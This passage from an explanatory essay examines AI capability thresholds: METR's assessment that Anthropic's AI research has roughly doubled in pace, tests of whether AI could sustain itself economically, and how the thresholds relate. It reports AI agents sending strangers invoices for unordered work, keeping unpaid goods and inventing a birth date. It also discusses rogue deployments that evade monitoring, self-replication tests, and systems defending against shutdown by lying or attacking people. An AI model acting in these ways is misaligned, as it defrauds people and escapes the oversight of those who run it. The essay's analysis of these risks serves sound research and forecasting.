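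- The speed-up is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

The words "or expects" let Anthropic meet the threshold based on a forecast. The second part is also easy to meet, because "plausibly" means nobody has to prove that AI caused the speed-up. Neither part requires people to stop doing research, so this is a threshold for acceleration, not recursive AI.

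Earlier versions gave more weight to replacing researchers. In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels. A model would reach one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the other if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

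Anthropic (2026) rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, saying it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and make its decisions more transparent. It then changed the AI research threshold twice more, first in April, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026).

A dispute over Anthropic's February risk report shows why a threshold based on full automation was inadequate. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research in any field. In a review published in May, METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but not the argument, partly because it left out the possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research before fully automating it. The July threshold covers this possibility, including the case of a model that can't do everything a new employee does but makes every existing employee much faster.

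Measuring speed gives a late warning, though, because progress has to speed up for some months before anyone can distinguish a new trend from one model that happened to be unusually good. By then, the AI responsible has already been at work for months. Forecasts can give earlier warning, but outsiders can't check them without the company's data.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR held about fifteen interviews and examined Anthropic's internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use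 of its models for the analysis. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) adds that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models.

The main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they had risen since. It dated unreleased models by when most Anthropic employees got access to them.

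| Estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the result because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa explains that the estimate can range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumed distribution of benchmark task difficulty, and that METR thought most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well.

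METR offers two explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's own index may have understated the abilities of its older models, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case the lower figure underestimates its progress.

METR's baseline also differs slightly from the policy's, which is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR used the average over a period that lasted until October 2025. If Anthropic sustained a faster rate at some point before then, the policy's factor would be lower than 1.9. But engineers were already using AI agents to write code by the spring of 2025, so the baseline may include some help from AI, and removing it would raise the factor.

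### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but much less sure about the rest. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. In interviews, one researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more ideas, but another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

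If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times (80% of 0.9 is about 0.7). This assumes the causes add up separately, which they may not. A pace of 1.7 times would not meet a rule requiring AI to double progress by itself, but Anthropic's rule requires only that overall progress double and that AI be a plausible cause.

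*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment thread that began in 2024, offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's scores also started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI doing research, because agents weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. On this view, Anthropic may have got the same one-time boost from reasoning models a year later. Epoch AI found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models, which gives some support to the first half of the argument.

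The public data can't rule out a late start on reasoning models as the reason the line steepened, because that and help from AI would both steepen it from about the same date. METR's case that AI help was the cause depends on other evidence, most of which is not public.

One unusually good model could also have made the trend look steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace. Adding the newer unreleased models makes that reading hard to believe and raises the estimated acceleration factor from about 1.7 to 1.9. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier rate also fits well. That would still be a substantial acceleration, though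 not a doubling.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The removed evidence included estimates of progress in algorithms, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Anthropic said it removed this information because it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

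This weakens some conclusions more than others. Readers can see the index scores and draw their own trend lines, as dprkay did, but they have to take the 80% figure almost entirely on trust. The same is true of METR's finding that there were no obvious bottlenecks to further acceleration over the next year, which Lorica (2026) highlights in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

There are some reasons to extend that trust. METR disclosed where redactions affected its findings and that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. But METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies later if it criticised redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

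### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Between August and November, Anthropic and its reviewers gave at least six answers:

| Date in 2026 | Source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's public risk report | Research is significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| August | The private version of that report | Probably just under 2, but plausibly over |
| Early November | Anthropic's amended share prospectus | The company "may imminently meet" the threshold |
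| November 5 | METR's review of the August report | Plausible that the models of July 15 had already crossed it |
| November 6 | Cotra | Already crossed, judging by METR's assessment |
| November 10 | Anthropic's second amendment to the prospectus | Met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

Anthropic warned in its *Risk Report* (2026) that it had become less confident in the August verdict because its most concrete task tests had begun to saturate, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to detect improvement (Benzinga, 2026).

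Brinsa compares the public and private versions of the report. In private, Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below 2, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems fair, because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2.03, and the public wording made a result very close to the threshold look clearly below it.

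METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low. Low risk is consistent with crossing the threshold, because crossing it was meant as an early warning.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated November 9, says the model hasn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day's filing says the company has met it. The system card is about one model, while the filing is about the company's rate of progress and the models it expects to build. The policy counts expected progress, so the company can meet the threshold even if that model doesn't.

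People also reach different verdicts because they require different amounts of proof. The 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2. Someone who wants to be sure of a doubling before declaring the threshold crossed would say "not yet", while someone who wants to rule out a doubling before saying it hasn't been crossed would say "possibly". More data would narrow the interval, but a company that is improving quickly may pass 2 before the data arrive.

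### From doubled progress to research labour

Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, argues that doubling overall progress requires a much larger boost to researchers, because their labour is only one of the inputs.

Effective compute grows through more computing power and through better algorithms. Call their normal growth rates *c* and *a*. If total growth doubles while computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve *m* times as fast, where:

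$$2(c + a) = c + ma, \qquad \text{so} \qquad m = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

The value of *m* is 3 if computing power and algorithms normally contribute equally, and 2.5 if algorithms contribute twice as much. Cotra gives this range, then widens it to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Better algorithms also depend on two inputs, labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra uses a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard economic formula in which each input has a fixed weight, and makes the two equally important:

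$$\text{rate of algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

If AI doesn't change the amount of compute available for experiments, research labour has to rise by the square of the desired speed-up. A two- to threefold speed-up would therefore require 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Several months of faster progress have used up the easier improvements sooner, so Cotra suggests that the gain in labour today may be about 10 times, while stressing that it could be substantially more or less. It's as if each researcher got ten days of work done in one day. A team of ten would rarely get that much done.

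The answer depends heavily on the assumption of equal weights. The range of 4 to 9 would shrink to about 3 to 5 if labour had two-thirds of the weight, and rise to 8 to 27 if it had one-third. If the starting figure were METR's 1.4 instead of 2, algorithms would need to improve only 1.6 to 1.8 times as fast, which implies a labour gain of roughly 3 times before the allowance for harder ideas.

Cotra finds some support in informal polls at Anthropic, where employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. But they voted with emoji reactions in Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. Thomas Kwa (2026) of METR got a lower estimate from the amount of code. Anthropic had said its staff were merging 8 times as much code per day as before 2025. In a Cobb-Douglas model, this implies that coding agents alone made researchers about 2.8 times as productive, assuming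 the code was as good and as concise as before. This estimate is for the second quarter of 2026, so it doesn't contradict a higher one for October.

### Code, research share and staff estimates

Other indicators measure AI's part in the work more directly, but they give very different impressions.

| Indicator | Recent result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Code written by Claude at Anthropic | Over 90% in September 2026 | Who decided what to build |
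| Research led by Claude at Anthropic | 26% in August 2026 | Who chose the projects and judged the results |
| Staff estimates | 4 times the output in March, 12 times the speed in October | Whether the extra work led to better models |
| Tasks with a fixed goal | 52-fold speed-up of training code in April | Whether the goal was worth pursuing |
| Open-ended research tasks | No model met Epoch AI's standard in November | How much AI helps when people direct it |

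The share of code written by AI is the easiest of these measures to count and probably the least informative. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warned that lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. Infobae reported that the company's October securities filing put the share at over 90% and code per engineer in the third quarter at more than 45 times its 2024 level. Progress in capabilities had only about doubled. Engineers may now ask for tools they would once have done without, and some of that code doesn't contribute to the next model.

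The share of research led by Claude is a better measure because it counts whole pieces of work. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, but Anthropic calculated it from ratings by its own models. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may nearly automate it fully by the end of that year. This assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the research Claude already leads. If people have kept the projects that take the most judgment, the rise should slow.

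Staff estimates cover everything a person does, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In Anthropic's March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce 4 times as much as they would without AI. The company expected the true gain to be somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a fourfold gain very unlikely under a demanding definition, in which AI helps the company as much as if its employees did everything, including meetings and thinking, at four times their normal speed.

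Survey results also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents said AI had made them 3 times as fast but had raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. Such a gap can arise when AI greatly speeds up tasks that have little value.

Controlled trials could correct for such errors, but they have become harder to run. In February METR (2026) found that developers in its trial were leaving out tasks where they expected AI to help most, and that some of the most enthusiastic AI users weren't taking part, so the trial probably underestimated the benefit. A newer design avoids part of this problem by giving everyone the same task. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours to speed up a script for fine-tuning a model.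 The Fable 5 group matched the other group's final result after about 4.4 hours, making it 1.8 times as fast. This pilot used one task and compared two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with no AI.

### Fixed goals and open-ended research

AI does best when somebody has already set the goal. Anthropic asks each model it releases to speed up code that trains a small AI model as much as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4-fold. Mythos Preview's result is superhuman at one part of research, but a laboratory whose code is already efficient has limited gains left from speeding it up further.

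To test models' research judgment, Anthropic also collected 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's next step to the researcher's 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time. The improvement between models is encouraging for AI's prospects in research. But the 64% doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgment than human researchers, because Anthropic deliberately chose moments when they had gone wrong and the judge was also an AI.

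AI models look less capable on tests that give them more of the research to do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's tests of AI research skills in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). One of the new tasks was to design an evaluation that METR could use. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI designs useful. Similarly, no model met the standard for employees when Epoch AI tested models on its own work.

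These failures are consistent with a doubling of progress at Anthropic. A researcher with good ideas gains a great deal from an assistant that can test twenty of them in a day, even if the assistant has few good ideas of its own. Epoch AI and METR tested what models could do without such a researcher.

For the same reason, even Cotra's tenfold gain in labour wouldn't show that the loop had closed. If AI instantly did 90% of what a researcher used to do, and the researcher spent all day on the other 10%, the researcher would do ten times as much work, but research would stop if the researcher left. The figures for speed, code and project share could all keep rising while people still made the decisions that the work depends on. This is consistent with METR's assessment that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though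 Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

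## Judging whether an AI system could sustain itself

An AI that did all of its own research would still need someone to pay for its chips and electricity, while a self-sustaining AI would not. People use the term "self-sustaining" in two very different ways.

A system can meet the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues while operating among people and buying what it needs from them, as a small company does. The money can be earned or stolen.

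In January 2026, Planned Obsolescence defined Cotra's self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, along with the industry that supports them, that could go on copying itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, had already proposed a similar definition of AGI. According to Coinlive, he would apply the term to an AI that could carry on civilisation by itself, in a robot body, after everyone had disappeared.

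| | Self-sustaining AI | Self-sufficient AI population |
|---|---|---|
| What do we judge? | A system, or a group of copies | All the AI systems and machines that depend on one another |
| What does it need? | Money, computing power and a way to stay running | Power stations, chip factories, mines and robots |
| What can people do for it? | Sell it goods and services | Nothing |
| Must it make more copies? | No | Yes |
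| Must it defend itself? | Yes, but the definition doesn't specify against what | Only against wear, accidents and natural disasters |

### A checklist for survival

Hendrycks and colleagues give no test for self-sustaining AI. A system living in the human economy would need at least four abilities:

| Ability | What would count | What wouldn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Get computing power | It finds machines that can run it and gains the use of them | Its developer provides the machines |
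| Pay for it | Its income covers all its costs, including computing | Someone else pays the computing bill |
| Keep running | It pursues its plans for months without losing track | Staff remind it what it was doing |
| Recover from interruption | It comes back after a server fails or a provider closes its account | Its owner restores it from a backup |

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, divided the problem similarly in RepliBench, a set of tests from April 2025. The tests cover getting resources, obtaining a copy of a model's weights, setting the copy up on a new computer, and keeping it running there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, given ten tries at each. Models could rent cloud computers and get weights past simple security, but had trouble passing identity checks and setting up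 copies that would last. The institute concluded that none of the five posed a credible threat of replicating by itself. Those models are now old, and an open model wouldn't need to steal its weights because anyone can download them.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* has newer evidence on whether AI agents could stay in operation. METR studied whether the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one but couldn't make it highly robust against security and monitoring. METR expected this robustness to increase substantially within months, so the conclusion may already be out of date. Agents hiding inside an AI company also have an unusual advantage because the company already pays for their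 computers.

### Earning a living

An AI system running outside a company's own data centres has to get money. Researchers can test this ability fairly directly by giving an AI some cash and checking how much it has later. Much of the evidence comes from Andon Labs, a start-up that puts AI in charge of real and simulated businesses.

In Project Vend, Claude ran a small shop at Anthropic. Anthropic told it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and that Andon Labs staff would restock the shop for an hourly fee. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reported more than $14,000 in sales from seven AI-run vending machines, but didn't present this as profit.

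The best models now make money easily in simulations. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. Suppliers may cheat it or go out of business, customers demand refunds, and the test ends early if the model fails to pay the $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. GPT-6 Astra finished the year with an average of about $15,500. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranks GPT-6 Sol second with $14,428.

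A simulation can give a misleading result if the model recognises it. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came only 12th in November. The model identified the task as a test, recalled a paper about it, and treated a supplier's collapse as a possible trap. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to get wholesale prices.

Real shops have done much worse than simulated ones. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Stockholm café that opened in April with an AI manager called Mona and a $21,000 budget. Mona arranged the electricity, permits and hiring, but within about a month it had spent over $16,000 and taken in $5,700. Andon Labs hoped this was mostly setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) makes that explanation look weaker, reporting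 that in November the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in.

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, AI models invented and ran their own businesses, and all 15 lost money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from November 30. Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent little, though it sold nothing. Fable made 11 of the 12 sales but advertised heavily and lost an average of $203. The trial was very short, and most businesses run by people would probably lose money in their first three days too.

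### A break-even example

Those losses leave out the cost of running the models, which Andon Labs didn't publish. We can estimate it from a similar experiment. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents read 274 million tokens (pieces of words) and wrote 7.2 million over 72 hours. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives Fable 5.2's price as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At that price, the seven agents' work would have cost:

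$$274 \times \$8 + 7.2 \times \$40 = \$2{,}480$$

This is about $118 per agent per day, close to the $133 that Bottleneck Labs actually spent on a mixture of models. Adding it to Fable's results in the Andon Labs experiment gives a rough daily account for one business:

| Per business, per day | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales | $44 |
| Advertising and other business costs | −$107 |
| Result before computing | −$63 |
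| Computing | −$118 |
| **Result** | **−$181** |

At this rate, $1,000 would last about five and a half days. To break even with the same costs, the business would need sales of $225 a day, about five times what it had.

Better salesmanship would close part of the gap. Only 1.7% of the people who clicked on Fable's advertisements bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, the same advertisements would have brought in about 2.4 times as much money. Assuming that the extra orders cost nothing to fill, the average business would have lost only about $14 over the 77 hours, excluding computing costs. This supports Andon Labs' view that models are getting close to running a profitable business, although they would still have to earn the $118 a day that computing costs.

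That figure could easily be several times too high or too low. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes one agent that read 321 million tokens in one day, more than the seven agents read in three days. Discounts for rereading the same text can make such heavy reading much cheaper, and a smaller model would cost less. An agent can also save money by doing nothing. Almost all of the seven agents spent most of their time asleep, and one slept for over 40 hours straight.

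The simulated vending business seems to do much better at the same prices. A model writes 60 to 100 million tokens during the simulated year, which would cost $2,400 to $4,000 at Fable's price. A profit like Astra's, about $15,000, would cover that and the cost of reading about 1.4 billion tokens. So a model could support itself if real customers and suppliers were as easy to deal with as the simulated ones.

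A system that pays Anthropic or OpenAI by the token would also stop running if the company closed its account, even if it still had money. To be independent of its developer, it would need its own copy of the weights and enough rented chips to run them, and the cost could be quite different from that of buying tokens.

### Dishonest income, forgetting and recovery

The definition requires a system to acquire resources, but not to do so honestly. When sales didn't come, some of Bottleneck Labs' agents sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work nobody had ordered. A single agent was responsible for almost all of that amount. The invoices earned nothing, but Bottleneck Labs stopped the agents and cancelled the invoices, so we don't know how many people would have paid. Andon Labs likewise found that GPT-6 Sol kept simulated goods it hadn't paid for.

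Other models failed partly because they refused to take certain steps. GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on behalf of its businesses, and Fable wouldn't enter a false birth date on a form, while Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up. An examiner should record refusals separately from failures caused by a lack of skill, because retraining a model to stop refusing may be much easier than teaching it a new skill.

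Forgetting is a more basic obstacle to staying in operation. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of staff, and a member of Andon Labs blamed its limited context window, saying that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted in it. Stan (2026) recounts in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, an AI manager in San Francisco, forgot a policy it had written. The leading models in Vending-Bench 2 stay consistent through the whole simulated year, but that test gives them tools for notes and reminders, and running a vending machine involves fewer surprises than running a shop.

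Of the four abilities, recovery is the one with the least evidence. Vending-Bench 2 includes late deliveries and failed suppliers, but these interrupt the business rather than the model. A direct test, run on an isolated network, would be to switch off the system's server without warning and check whether the system came back on another machine that it had arranged and paid for.

### Power stations, chip factories and mines

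A system could pass every test on the checklist and still stop within days if people did, because nobody would be running the power stations. Cotra's population has to do all of this work itself:

| Part of the chain | Work to do without people | Why it's hard |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Mine very pure quartz and many other raw materials | The mines are scattered around the world |
| Chips | Turn the quartz into silicon wafers and etch circuits on them | Much of the know-how isn't written down |
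| Data centres | Construct buildings, lay cables, replace broken parts | The jobs vary and are often in awkward places |
| Power | Run, repair and eventually replace power stations | A long failure stops everything else |
| Robots | Build and repair the robots that do the rest | Robots have clumsy hands and wear out |

A population of AIs could start growing without new hardware by making its code more efficient and fitting more copies on the same chips. Planned Obsolescence predicts that such savings will eventually run out. The population would then have to expand its industry, find substitutes for scarce materials, and protect itself against dangers such as geomagnetic storms, which can damage power grids.

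Robots are the weakest part of the chain. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee agree that today's humanoid robots aren't very useful, but disagree about why. Cotra suspects that their main problem is poor control, which better AI could fix. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has written about self-driving cars and delivery robots for years, thinks their bodies also need to improve. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick something up without crushing it, which is harder for robots than dancing.

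Lee also worries about wear. If a population needed a million robots, and each had to return to the factory once a week because an elbow motor had worn out, the factories would have to repair a million robots a week. If each robot lasted a year between repairs, that number would fall to about 19,000. Human bodies can work for decades and heal minor injuries, such as a cut finger, by themselves.

The time it would take to make enough robots depends on how many the population needs. Cotra believes manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year. If they made 10,000 this year and doubled their output every year, the total would pass one million in the seventh year and 100 million in the fourteenth, assuming none wore out. Lee doubts we can extrapolate like this before a good, repairable robot exists. Six years earlier, he had visited a company whose simple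 delivery robots seemed ready to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere.

Robots that could do the physical work would also need the workers' practical knowledge. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry vanishes, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, and thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of workers in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her argument about profit is weaker for the many small suppliers further up the supply chain, where automation is less profitable. For those suppliers, she is counting on general-purpose robots.

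Neither Lee nor Cotra has figures for how automated the chain is today. Lee guesses that chip factories have already automated most routine tasks and keep people for repairs and unusual faults. Cotra would like someone to map the whole chain and count the people it needs. She guesses that the current AI population depends on tens of millions of people.

Lee expects this number to fall more slowly than the amount of automation suggests. A cheap machine bolted to the floor can do most of a job, while a person does the rest by carrying parts to it. Companies might therefore automate 99% of the work and still need somebody at every mine. On this view, the number of useful humanoid robots is a better sign of progress than the share of work that machines do. Cotra would also count specialised robots, and warns that a superintelligence might avoid the problem by inventing tiny, partly biological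 machines that copy themselves, which could not be predicted by counting robots.

### Why deployment counts

An AI may be able to run a power station but not be allowed to. If people kept running the power stations, there would be no self-sufficient AI population, however capable the AI was. Buterin's definition, by contrast, depends only on what an AI could do if it had a robot body.

Cotra considers this dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and chip manufacturers to automate their work as soon as AI can do it, because it would be faster and cheaper, and doubts that regulation or habit would delay them by more than a couple of years. A forecast based on her definition shows where she disagrees with someone who thinks people will keep these jobs for decades. Deployment also leaves physical evidence, since an inspector can count robots and visit factories, while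 an untested ability may be invisible.

However, the definition gives a late warning. It also has an awkward borderline case, since AIs that lacked the necessary robots when everyone died might build them before the power failed. Whether they met the definition would then depend on how long the power grid could run unattended, as well as on the AIs.

Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell whether a self-sufficient AI population exists. AI would do most of the research and robots much of the physical work, but people would still do odd jobs throughout the process. We couldn't easily tell which of those jobs required a person and which were done by people only because it was convenient.

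Trial runs without staff would help, but short ones would miss rare problems. Suppose that about once every five years, a power station needs a repair that only a person can do. A one-month trial would have about a 1 in 60 chance of revealing the problem. The same trial at 1,000 similar stations would probably reveal it about 17 times, but each station would still get spare parts from suppliers with human workers.

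### "Indefinitely" and "defend"

No test can last indefinitely, and a successful trial shows less than one might think. If a system fails at random times and lasts *L* years on average, its chance of surviving a trial of *T* years is:

$$e^{-T/L}$$

A system that lasts four months on average has a 5% chance of surviving a full year. So at the usual 95% confidence level, a year without failure rules out only average lifetimes shorter than about four months. If 100 copies all survived the year, that would rule out averages below about 33 years, assuming the copies fail independently. But they might all fail together if one cloud provider banned them. A more informative test is to run a system for a fixed period and deliberately take away its server, its provider and its main source of income during that time.

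"Defend" is even vaguer. The definition covers a program that protects itself against disk failure by making a nightly backup. It also covers a system that protects itself by lying to its owner or attacking the people who come to unplug it, although only these last two would alarm most people. A claim that a system can defend itself should therefore specify the threat, because surviving a disk failure is ordinary engineering, while surviving a government that can order every cloud provider to remove the system would be extraordinary.

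### People who help

Almost every AI-run business so far has had human help. Mona's baristas make the coffee. Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Even in the 15 businesses that were supposed to run without human help, Andon Labs supplied the bank accounts and payment systems, and GPT-6.2 Astra asked for help 21 times.

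When a person helps an AI system keep running, it seems reasonable to judge whether the system is sustaining itself by asking whether that person would do the same for any paying customer. A barista who works for wages would, as would an electricity company, so hiring one is a way of acquiring resources. A researcher who provides a bank account because the experiment needs one is doing part of the system's job. An admirer who shelters an AI for free is harder to classify. The system would not be supporting itself, but it would still be running, so someone worried about removing it should count the admirer's help.

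Cotra's definition allows no human helpers, which makes it clearer but leaves out some important cases. She and Lee discuss one in which an AI makes all the decisions and people wearing cameras and earpieces do whatever physical work it asks for. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace those people, though he hopes nobody would put up with it. He thinks the AI would need tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests that with enough robots it might need only thousands. These workers would be much easier to replace than chip engineers, because the AI would already have the expertise. A useful count of the people AI still depends on would therefore include what they know as well as how many there are.

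## Checking whether one threshold implies another

To show that one threshold doesn't imply another, we only need a coherent example, real or hypothetical, of a system that meets the first but not the second. An AI that depends on millions of workers could still be far more intelligent than any of them, so a superintelligent AI isn't necessarily self-sustaining. But separately defined thresholds may be met close together, so the likely time between them matters too.

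### AGI and recursive AI

A system could meet the threshold for AGI without meeting the one for recursive AI. The standard for the AGI score is a well-educated adult, who can't run an AI laboratory. The score doesn't cover planning a training run or working out why one failed, so a system could get full marks and be no more use to an AI company than a clever graduate in another subject. AGI does imply recursive AI for people who define AGI as the automation of AI research, but only because of that definition.

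An AGI that lacked the training to do AI research might soon acquire it. Graduates can take doctorates, and a system that learned as well as an adult could do the same. At 50 times human speed, five years of study would take about five weeks. *From AGI to ASI* adds that AGIs no better than people at AI research could still speed it up by being numerous and fast. But the experiments in a machine learning doctorate wouldn't run 50 times faster, and many people with doctorates could never lead a research programme.

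Recursive AI without AGI is also possible. A research system that couldn't process audio would lose up to 10% of the AGI score, but this would hardly affect its work, since training logs are text. It could also forget everyday conversations between sessions, as long as it kept good records of its experiments.

AI may not need much originality to automate AI research. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, argues in *Automating AI Research* that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas, but that most progress in the field comes from scaling up a system that works, finding out what breaks, and fixing it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) notes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI has solved famous math problems while showing little sign that it can ask deep new questions. He thinks this weakness matters less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand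 why something is true, while AI companies mainly want to know whether a new method works.

A recursive AI may need to be more general than either argument implies, because it has to evaluate new models. To decide whether a new model is better, it has to know what people want models for, and that could require broad knowledge of human work. It still wouldn't need some human abilities, such as hearing.

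Recursive AI doesn't have to lead to superintelligence. Suppose its first successor is one unit better, the next adds half a unit, the next a quarter, and so on. The total gain never reaches two units, so if superintelligence requires a gain of three, none of the successors will reach it.

Gains might also stay inside AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, notes that METR's evidence from Anthropic concerns the automation of AI research and has no bearing on whether automated researchers could then build a system that beats experts in every field. That step may depend on data from those other fields, which an AI can't collect just by being good at AI research. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but doesn't try to settle the matter. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates the same two steps and takes the evidence as strong support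 for early automation of AI research, but only moderate support for an intelligence explosion afterwards. Progress has roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which rules out the strictest claims about bottlenecks but not a shortage that starts to limit progress later.

### Survival and intelligence

Persistence takes very little intelligence. Bacteria have persisted for billions of years, and some computer worms have kept spreading long after their creators abandoned them. A worm acquires resources by taking over other people's machines, and it may disable the software that would remove it. A somewhat more adaptable program that could find new weaknesses as people patched the old ones might last indefinitely, even if it couldn't understand a short story.

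This example works only for a program that lives off the human economy. Planned Obsolescence concludes that a self-sufficient AI population would need a very broad range of extreme abilities, including the ability to discover new science. Such a population, taken as a whole, would almost certainly be AGI, even if each member were a specialist. It wouldn't have to be recursive AI, because it could copy its members without improving them. Cotra expects that it would quickly train much more capable systems, but leaves this out of the definition to keep the threshold minimal.

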